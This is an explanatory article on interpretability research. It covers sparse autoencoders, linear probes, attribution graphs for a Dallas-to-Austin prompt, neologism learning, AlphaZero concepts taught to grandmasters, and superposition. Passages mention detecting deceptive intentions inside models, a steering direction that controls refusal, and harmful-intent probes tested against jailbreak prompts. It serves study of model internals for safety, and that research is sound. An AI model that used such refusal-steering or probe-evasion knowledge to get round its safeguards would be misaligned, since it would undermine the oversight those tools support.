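# Choosing concepts and judging explanations in interpretability research: faithfulness and usefulness

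## What an explanation of a model's internals consists of

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text using billions of numbers that no programmer wrote. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts these numbers until the outputs are good. Even the people who trained the network largely don't know what it has learned.

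An explanation of a model's internals describes some of the numbers inside the model in terms a person can follow, for example by saying that one part of the network represents Texas or that another makes a refusal more likely. Whoever writes the explanation has to choose which concepts to state it in, meaning categories or quantities such as "Texas" or "refusal", and what standard to judge it by. Many researchers want it to match the computation the model performs. Others care more about whether it helps them predict or change what the model does, or summarise much of its behaviour briefly. The choice matters for AI safety because one hoped-for use of interpretability methods is to find intentions, such as deception, that a model's outputs do not reveal (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

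### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one new token at a time. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list layer by layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which starts as the token's initial representation.

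A neuron is one of the numbers inside an MLP. If a neuron took a large value on the word "blue" and stayed near zero elsewhere, and if raising it made blue things more likely to appear in the output, a researcher could reasonably assign the concept "blue" to it. But most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

For this reason, researchers often look at directions instead. A list of activations is also a point in a space with one axis per number, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern across many numbers. In a toy case with two neurons, the direction might be (0.6, 0.8). We measure how strongly it is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. Activations of (3, 4) give 5. Activations of (4, −3) give 0, even though the first neuron is more active, because the result depends on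 both neurons.

Directions may also explain why some neurons are polysemantic. A space with two axes has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three that are 120 degrees apart if some interference between them is acceptable. A space with thousands of axes has an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis is that models use such directions to represent more concepts than they have neurons, with each concept spread over many neurons. Barez and colleagues still treat this as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways. They are also cautious about whether concepts correspond to directions, because there is good evidence that some do and good evidence that others do not. "Unit" will therefore mean any part of a model to which someone might assign a concept, whether a neuron, a direction or a larger subspace.

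### The basic tools

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to connect units with concepts. A researcher can start with a concept and search the network for a unit that corresponds to it, or split the network into units and then work out what each one does.

A researcher who starts with a concept can search for it with a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To find out whether a layer encodes the grammatical gender of nouns, for example, the researcher runs many labelled sentences through the model, records the activations and fits a weighted sum that predicts the label. The fitted weights define a direction in activation space. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. More complicated probes have a further problem,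 because they may compute the property themselves from other information.

A sparse autoencoder starts from the network and needs no labels. It is a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises this loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · ‖dᵢ‖

Here x is the original activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, dᵢ is the i-th direction in the dictionary and fᵢ(x) is how active that direction is. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is a sparsity penalty that grows with total activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between them. The resulting directions are called learned features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million learned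 features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

People chose the name "Golden Gate Bridge" afterwards, by looking at the texts on which the learned feature was active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in the loss rewards directions that a person can interpret. Templeton and colleagues therefore asked for two kinds of evidence before accepting a label: the concept should reliably be present in the text when the feature is active, and changing the feature's activity should change the model's behaviour in a relevant way.

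That second kind of evidence requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's internal state. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the researcher sets a unit's activation to zero or to its average value and sees what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, the researcher instead replaces the activation with its value from a run on a different input. Both methods measure the unit's effect by scoring the output, for example by how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, and subtracting the score after the replacement from the score in the normal run. Ablation gives evidence about whether the unit is necessary for a behaviour, while patching can show whether it is sufficient to carry the behaviour over to another input. A null result is hard to interpret because the model may have a second pathway that does the same job.

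Researchers usually use a steering vector to produce a behaviour. In the most common method, they average the activations on prompts that show the behaviour, subtract the average on prompts that lack it, and add the difference to the activations while the model runs. Researchers have found a single direction that makes models more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show that it is the only direction involved in refusal, or that it fully describes how the model represents refusal.

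Finally, a circuit describes how units work together. It is a part of the model's computational graph in which the nodes are units or whole components and the edges are the routes by which one affects another. In a much-studied example, two attention heads (subdivisions of an attention layer) together continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence A B C A B, they raise the probability that C comes next.

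### A worked example: the capital of the state containing Dallas

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025), the best-known use of these tools, studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model outputs "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model may do the same, or it may have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training. The output is the same either way, so it cannot show which process the model used.

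Because neurons are polysemantic, the team did not trace the answer through them but trained a replacement model, in which more readable parts stand in for the network's MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The replacement parts form a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation it receives, a transcoder receives an MLP's input and learns to reproduce its output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature learned at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Training again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million learned features.

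The researchers then tailored the replacement model to a single prompt. They fixed the attention patterns at the values observed in the original model and added correction terms, called error nodes, for whatever the transcoder got wrong. With these fixed, the influence of one learned feature on another is the activity of the source times the weight of the connection. These influences form an attribution graph, a circuit for one prompt. The graph is far too large to read, so an algorithm prunes it. Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth, and that hundreds of nodes often remain. People then name the remaining learned features by hand and merge related ones into groups.

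In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, a "Dallas" group raises the activity of a "Texas" group, and a "capital" group raises the activity of a "say a capital" group. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both raise the activity of a "say Austin" group. So the learned features in the "Texas" group are active before the model outputs its answer, as the two-step account requires. Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence that the model uses a shortcut alongside the two steps.

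So far the graph was a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the team tested by intervening on the original model, with names and groups fixed in advance. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, activity in "Texas" fell, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that were not capitals. For the most telling test, they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and grouped the learned features that now took the place of "Texas" under the name "California". When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", the model answered "Sacramento".

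### Two models in one experiment

The learned features in this experiment belong to the replacement model, but the answer "Sacramento" comes from the original model. Much of the later argument about faithfulness depends on this difference.

A replacement model can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Ameisen and colleagues ran one in full, without corrections, for a smaller 18-layer model. Its likeliest next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy prompts where the original was more than 80% confident. The version tailored to a single prompt matches the original exactly, but only because its error nodes correct every discrepancy, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the tailored version to an approximation of a curve near one point, which is exact there but can be badly off elsewhere.

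Interventions are informative because they move the model away from that point. Šekrst and Geld observe that if the transcoder had misrepresented the original model's computation, it would have tended to predict effects that then failed to appear, and "Sacramento" did appear. They add that this reduces the dependence on the transcoder but doesn't remove it, because the researchers were still manipulating the transcoder's features. Part of the evidence should also count for less, because the intervention holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that direct effects on learned features before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. By that standard, "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than the fall in "Texas" when they suppressed "Dallas".

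The method's coverage is also limited. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph includes information that moved between words but not the reason it moved. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap. The Dallas prompt was a success, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist and make no claim about how common those mechanisms are.

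*ADAG* (2026), which presents a method for automatically describing attribution graphs, traces nearly the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with less clear results. The graph contains many weak groups whose names refer to other states and their capitals, and these hardly affect the output. Steering the group named "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. This fits the two-step account well, since removing the need for a capital would leave the state. Steering the "Dallas Texas" group had less effect. "Austin" remained the most likely answer at 52.7%, ahead of "Oklahoma" at 22.1%. The model, the groups and the method all differ from Anthropic's, so this does not contradict the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it does make it risky to assume that every model has one "Texas" step on which the answer depends.

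### Three questions about the "Texas" step

Even if the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku are sound, one can still ask why the explanation uses the concept "Texas". The transcoder supplied a set of learned features, and people supplied the word and decided which learned features to group. Ameisen and colleagues report that, in another example, they merged three learned features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the initial D mattered for that prompt. They also include polysemantic learned features in a group if these share the relevant aspect. So the grouping depends on the prompt and on the claim the researcher wants to make. The concept "the place whose capital is Austin" would fit the swap to "California" as well as "Texas" does. Separating the two would require other prompts, for instance to test whether the same learned features are active,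 and matter, when the question is about the governor of Texas.

The account could have the right concepts and still be false about the mechanism, if the shortcut contributed most to the model's answer and the "Texas" step only a little. The account might also be useful, either for predicting the model's errors about other cities or for correcting a false belief about one state without affecting the rest. It could be true without helping with either task.

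Researchers have proposed several standards that bear on these questions:

- Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the computation that produces the model's behaviour; formal tests of it mostly build on interventions like the swap.
- Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and the two-step story would be plausible even if the model had memorised the answer.
- Truthfulness applies to verbal descriptions of an internal state, including those that another model writes, and asks whether each statement is true of that state.
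- Identifiability is whether the available evidence leaves only one explanation standing, up to differences that do not matter.
- Predictive usefulness is how much an explanation improves forecasts of what the model will do on new inputs.
- Control is how reliably and specifically someone can change behaviour by acting on what the explanation names.
- Organisation is how much behaviour a set of concepts covers, and how briefly.

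In practice, researchers often combine some of these. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as control. This definition requires knowledge that is both about the mechanism and useful, but it is possible to have one without the other. A steering vector may change behaviour reliably even though its maker knows almost nothing about the mechanism. A printout of every weight in Claude 3.5 Haiku would match the computation perfectly but wouldn't help anyone predict what the model will do.

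## Human concepts, learned features and new words

In the Dallas example, the learned features came first and the name "Texas" came afterwards. A researcher who starts from a concept instead has to define it with examples, and the choice of examples affects what the researcher finds. Some researchers think neither approach is enough, because a model may make distinctions that people have no words for, and they propose coining new words.

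### Concepts defined by examples

Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, show how a set of examples becomes a concept. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. The researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and fits a linear probe to the activations at one layer. The probe separates the two sets at this boundary:

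w · a + b = 0

Here, a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The concept activation vector is w, which is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped pictures. To see how strongly the network associates stripes with zebras, the researcher measures how closely w lines up with the direction for the class "zebra".

Like any linear probe, the method finds only information that a weighted sum can read off. But researchers can use it to look for any concept they have examples of, which is useful when they already know what they want to find, such as harmful requests.

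The weak point of defining a concept by examples is that they underdetermine it. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) starts from the philosophical distinction between a concept's extension, which is everything that falls under it, and its meaning. A set of examples is only part of the extension, and many different concepts share that part. A direction that separates the examples perfectly may therefore stand for any of the concepts that fit them.

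Räz connects this with two older arguments. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the best hypothesis on a limited list may be false if the true one isn't on the list. This "bad lot" problem affects network dissection, a method that compares the image regions where a neuron is most active with regions labelled from a fixed set of concepts. The method cannot find a concept outside that set, even if the network uses it. People could inspect the regions themselves, but they would then face a second problem, W. V. O. Quine's indeterminacy of reference. For example, in a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars, network dissection found a neuron that matched "airplane", but the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an airplane.

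More varied examples help rule out rival concepts. Adding shiny tubes that are not airplanes to the counterexamples would eliminate one, though a finite set of examples always leaves others. Räz recommends checking whether methods with different weaknesses find the same concept, and building synthetic datasets in which the intermediate concepts are also labeled. Agreement between methods raises confidence only to the extent that the methods are independent and reasonably good.

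Language researchers run into the same problem. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a dataset of texts by humans and by ChatGPT. A single learned feature told the two apart with an AUC of 0.82, meaning it had an 82% chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing would give 50%. But the feature was mostly active on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space, so someone who trained a probe on the last token could mistake a full-stop detector for a detector of AI writing.

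### Features proposed by an algorithm

A sparse autoencoder usually produces too many learned features for people to name by hand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe the usual automatic procedure. Researchers give a language model texts on which a feature is strongly active and texts on which it is not, and the model names the feature by proposing a concept that the first group shares. To check the name, a language model marks which texts in a sample contain the concept, and the researchers measure how well the marks agree with the feature's activity.

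Naming a feature from the texts that activate it is another inference from examples, and it can fail in the way Räz describes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a learned feature with the automatic label "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC dropped to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was most active on the English and inactive on the French. "The English words 'living room'" would have been a better name, but no collection of English texts could have shown that. In another case the label was wrong, because a feature described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" detected Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989.

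Learned features can also match a concept more closely than human labels do. The same team found a feature that was active on ungrammatical text but often conflicted with the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the disputed sentences were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models judged 1,000 sentences from the dataset, their majority vote differed from a quarter of the labels. On mislabeled sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the dataset, though the probe could also have revealed that the labels were faulty.

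Unsupervised methods for finding a model's concepts still depend on human assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. Some popular designs add the assumption that a feature's activity is rarely both small and important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't treat this reliance on assumptions as a defect to remove. No algorithm can separate the factors behind a dataset without some assumption about its structure, so researchers need to judge whether their assumptions are good ones.

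This is hard to check on a language model because nobody has a list of its true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore uses synthetic data whose features are known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variance. On this evidence, the similar share of variance captured by Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries is little evidence that their features are the right ones. Synthetic data may, however, be harder or easier than real activations.

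### Which method detects a known concept better?

If learned features match the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few of them should need fewer training examples than an ordinary probe and be less affected by accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and recorded the activations at the last token. They trained five standard kinds of classifier on the raw activations. For the sparse autoencoder, they picked the 16 or 128 learned features whose average activity differed most between the two answers and trained a classifier on those alone.

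For the main comparison, they imitated a practitioner with several tools available. On each task, they chose the probe that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with sparse autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. When training data were plentiful and balanced, a sparse autoencoder probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. The team then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one of the answers rare, or flipping up to half of the labels. The learned features didn't meaningfully improve the average score under any of these conditions. They also tended to do worse on eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, including the one with the French living rooms.

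Some early results had looked better. When the team used each feature's maximum over the whole text, the sparse autoencoder probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared when the team looked hard for a strong baseline, although the team had wanted the sparse autoencoders to win.

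Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task directly relevant to safety. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks, additions meant to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The hard test used other datasets, jailbreaks absent from the training data, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

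An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the hard test. No single learned feature could fit the training data, but a probe on about 20 of them could. That probe did well on similar new prompts but was distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the hard test. Training the sparse autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team later cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, partly because of these results. However, the learned features helped the team notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and the team removed these differences before running the comparison.

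Peng and colleagues suggest that the detection scores are poor because a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations, so a detector that uses the approximation has less information than one that uses the original. One of the DeepMind results supports this. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the reconstructed activations, it too did worse on the hard test. But Smith and colleagues also mention that the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the linear probe combines many concepts and the sparse autoencoder correctly has no feature for it. So a learned feature can be a worse detector than a probe without being a worse description of the model. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even a model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage.

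Peng and colleagues observe that the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect, produce or remove it. The positive results come from tasks in which the researcher is trying to find the concept. To find out what makes readers click on a headline, for example, a researcher can train a sparse autoencoder on headlines, look for features that predict clicks and read their names. The concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise, but the researcher did not know beforehand that it mattered. An ordinary probe is little help here because someone has to choose its concept first.

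The distinction fits the evidence reasonably well, but simple methods can sometimes discover things too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most to punctuation, so the probe would have exposed the full-stop problem without any learned features. They still think sparse autoencoders have a theoretical advantage, because they can separate many factors where a probe gives a single coarse one.

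The low recovery rate on synthetic data also limits what researchers can conclude from learned features. An incomplete list of features matters little when they use it to suggest hypotheses, because they can test each hypothesis separately. But they can't conclude that a model lacks a certain kind of concept just because no such feature turned up, unless the list is nearly complete.

How well sparse autoencoders work on known concepts isn't settled either. In the version of their paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, Peng and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and acknowledge increasingly positive results on such concepts, especially when cost matters. These studies don't reverse the earlier comparisons, but they are a reason not to treat those comparisons as the limit of what the method can do.

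### New words for a model's distinctions

Probes and automatic labels describe a model in existing human words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this vocabulary is too small, because people and models divide the world into different concepts. Even when a model's concept resembles a human one, a familiar name can hide the differences. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways not yet understood.

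They also think an explanation should meet the same demands as a successful word. A word has to apply often enough to be worth having, so it can't include every detail, but it also has to convey something definite. A complete account of a network's weights is too detailed to meet the first demand, and a list of its outputs gives too little information about what it will do next.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but they argue that a long description would be too cumbersome to use in place of a new word. People could manage without the word "house", but they would have to describe one every time, and they couldn't form "houseboat". Others expect the gap between human and model concepts to close by itself as models improve, whereas Hewitt and colleagues expect it to widen once models do things that no person knows how to do. Their argument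 about cumbersome descriptions is stronger than their argument about the gap. However, it supports new words only as a convenience, so it is no reason to think that there are concepts people cannot grasp.

In their method, a researcher adds a new token to the model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the input. Each training prompt contains the new word and is paired with one response that shows the concept and one that does not. In one experiment, they had Gemma score several of its own responses to each question, then trained a word on the best and worst of each set. When asked for responses that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma gave its own answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5. When asked for the opposite, it gave them an average of 3.2, and the example they print is a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu. The new word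 thus revealed that refusals often came last by Gemma's standard of quality.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked whether a model can translate such a word back into English. They trained words for seven simple concepts in a small Gemma model and had it answer a questionnaire about each word or list synonyms. A stronger model condensed the questionnaire answers into a description. They tested each translation by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether it had the same effect, a method they call plug-in evaluation. The scores below show what percentage of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples was closed by each version.

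| What the word was trained to produce | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

Most descriptions worked nearly as well as the word itself. Some synonyms were strange. In an earlier, informal trial, Gemma had offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produces one-sentence answers. When the team asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, where the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. The concept behind it, brevity, is an ordinary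 human one, but people have no reason to expect this English word to produce it.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a translation is right. The description for wrong answers scored 127, higher than the new word, but it was an instruction to be unhelpful and brief, to answer with random words or characters, and perhaps to refuse. Following it will certainly produce incorrect answers, but a reader would not learn from it that the word had been trained on responses that were simply wrong. The test compares effects on one measured quality, and many instructions can have the same effect, just as many concepts can fit the same set of examples.

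### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A stronger case for concepts that people lack would come from a system that is better than people at something. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack and tried to teach them to some of the best players in the world.

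The researchers had first checked whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games lack. They fed the network positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions the activations spanned for each. In one late layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games, which suggests but doesn't prove that AlphaZero's games contain something extra.

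To find individual concepts, they used the search that AlphaZero runs before each move, which compares possible continuations. They took the continuation it preferred and a worse one, and looked for a direction v that was at least as strongly present in the better continuation at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations at step t of the better and the worse continuation. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v, and minimising it pushes most entries to zero. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something. The calculation uses no human labels. The team applied the method to positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength chose different moves, to favour ideas that the program learned late.

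Many of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them twice. They first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of the relevant moves, trained it on positions that exemplified the concept, and tested it on new ones. They kept a concept only if training on its positions helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from directions typical of AlphaZero's games than from directions typical of human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

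Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

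All four players improved. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because the usual calculation gives at least 0.3 for gains and losses spread this way. Even with a standard error of 0.3, the average gain would be more than twice the standard error.

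It is less certain how much of the grandmasters' improvement came from the concepts. The study had a comparison group trained on random positions for the student network, but none for the grandmasters. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it, and they present the study as a proof of concept.

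The teaching depended little on words, as one concept shows. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on another square, where it provoked a pawn advance that weakened the black king, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a long-term advantage. Without that pawn advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game. Schut and colleagues tried to describe what this puzzle had in common with the others for the same concept, but admitted that their description might not capture it. The grandmaster still improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

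### Could some concepts be impossible to translate?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the set of concepts a machine can use, C_M, from the set a person can understand, C_H. People may be able to learn some concepts in C_M but outside C_H from a good explanation, as they apparently did with the chess concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if it affects the model's computation but nobody can effectively translate it into human terms. If a model depends heavily on alien concepts, explanations of it will have gaps that better methods cannot fill.

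Interpretability research rests on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence like a neural network, given enough time and the right aids. Its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form. The principle applies only to intelligences within a certain "explanatory complexity class", which they leave to later work to define.

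They consider the weak form a precondition for the whole field. That seems right if the goal is understanding, but less clearly so for control. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim note that having a word for a concept is different from understanding it, and a person could use such a word to steer a model without knowing what it means. Hewitt and colleagues later trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability, a quality with no everyday name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead.

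It is hard to say what would show that a concept cannot be translated. Researchers would first need an intervention to establish that the concept affects the model's behaviour. People would then have to fail to apply it to new cases, even after the best descriptions and lessons anyone could devise. But they might fail because the lessons were poor or too short, or because the algorithm had returned a mixture of several concepts, so the same procedure would have to succeed on known concepts of similar difficulty. Even this result would not refute the strong principle, which only requires that some adequate explanation exists. The weak principle is easier to test if researchers can agree on a measure of "most", such as the share of a model's behaviour that people can predict using concepts they understand.

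Plug-in evaluation does not yet pass that check on known concepts. One word was trained to mean frequent use of "like". The word itself closed 103% of the gap, but its description closed only 32%. Someone who didn't know how the word had been trained might conclude that it stood for an alien concept, even though "use the word 'like' a lot" translates it completely.

The chess study is better evidence for optimism because it suggests that people can learn some machine concepts that nobody has managed to put into words. It cannot show how common such concepts are, because the four grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already been able to learn, and all four were among the strongest players alive.

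## When one unit counts as one concept

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI described a neuron that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. It was neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. According to the description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The neuron became a standard example of polysemanticity, and examples like it led much of the field to study learned features instead of neurons.

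One of those researchers, Nick Cammarata, has since changed his mind. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability startup Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that the neuron responds to a V shape. Both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle have this shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it.

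Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is a weaker claim than that the neuron detects only V shapes. If it detected only V shapes, a flame and a cat's face with equally sharp Vs should activate it equally. If it still detects cats as such, the cat's face should activate it more. A full account would also have to cover the cat legs.

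### Superposition and recursive generalization

Polysemanticity is what researchers observe, and superposition is one explanation of it. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out superposition in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, which works only if few of those concepts are present at the same time.

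A small case shows why. Suppose a network has two neurons and five concepts, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When only concept 1 is present, at strength 1, measuring the activations along the five directions gives:

1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

A threshold just above 0.31 removes the false readings. But if concepts 1 and 3 are present together, the readings are:

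0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50

Concept 2 now has the strongest reading, even though it is absent. Training would therefore favour this arrangement only for concepts that rarely occur together, and those tend to be unrelated. The arrangement would also make the neurons polysemantic. For example, if concept 1 lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron has positive activity for concepts 1, 2 and 5.

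Neurons can also be polysemantic without any such crowding. Two concepts could lie along the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and the first neuron would respond to both. So a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, and evidence against superposition does not prove that each neuron represents one concept. Cammarata argues against superposition and also argues that most neurons have one main job, but either claim could be true without the other.

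His alternative explanation is recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. In his example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this explanation is right, researchers can study neurons directly, because the things that share a neuron are related. Under superposition, those things have almost no relation to one another, so researchers have to untangle the network first, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

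Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained it with newer architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99–100% were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. If a shortage of neurons caused them to mix unrelated things, the small versions should have shown that mixing.

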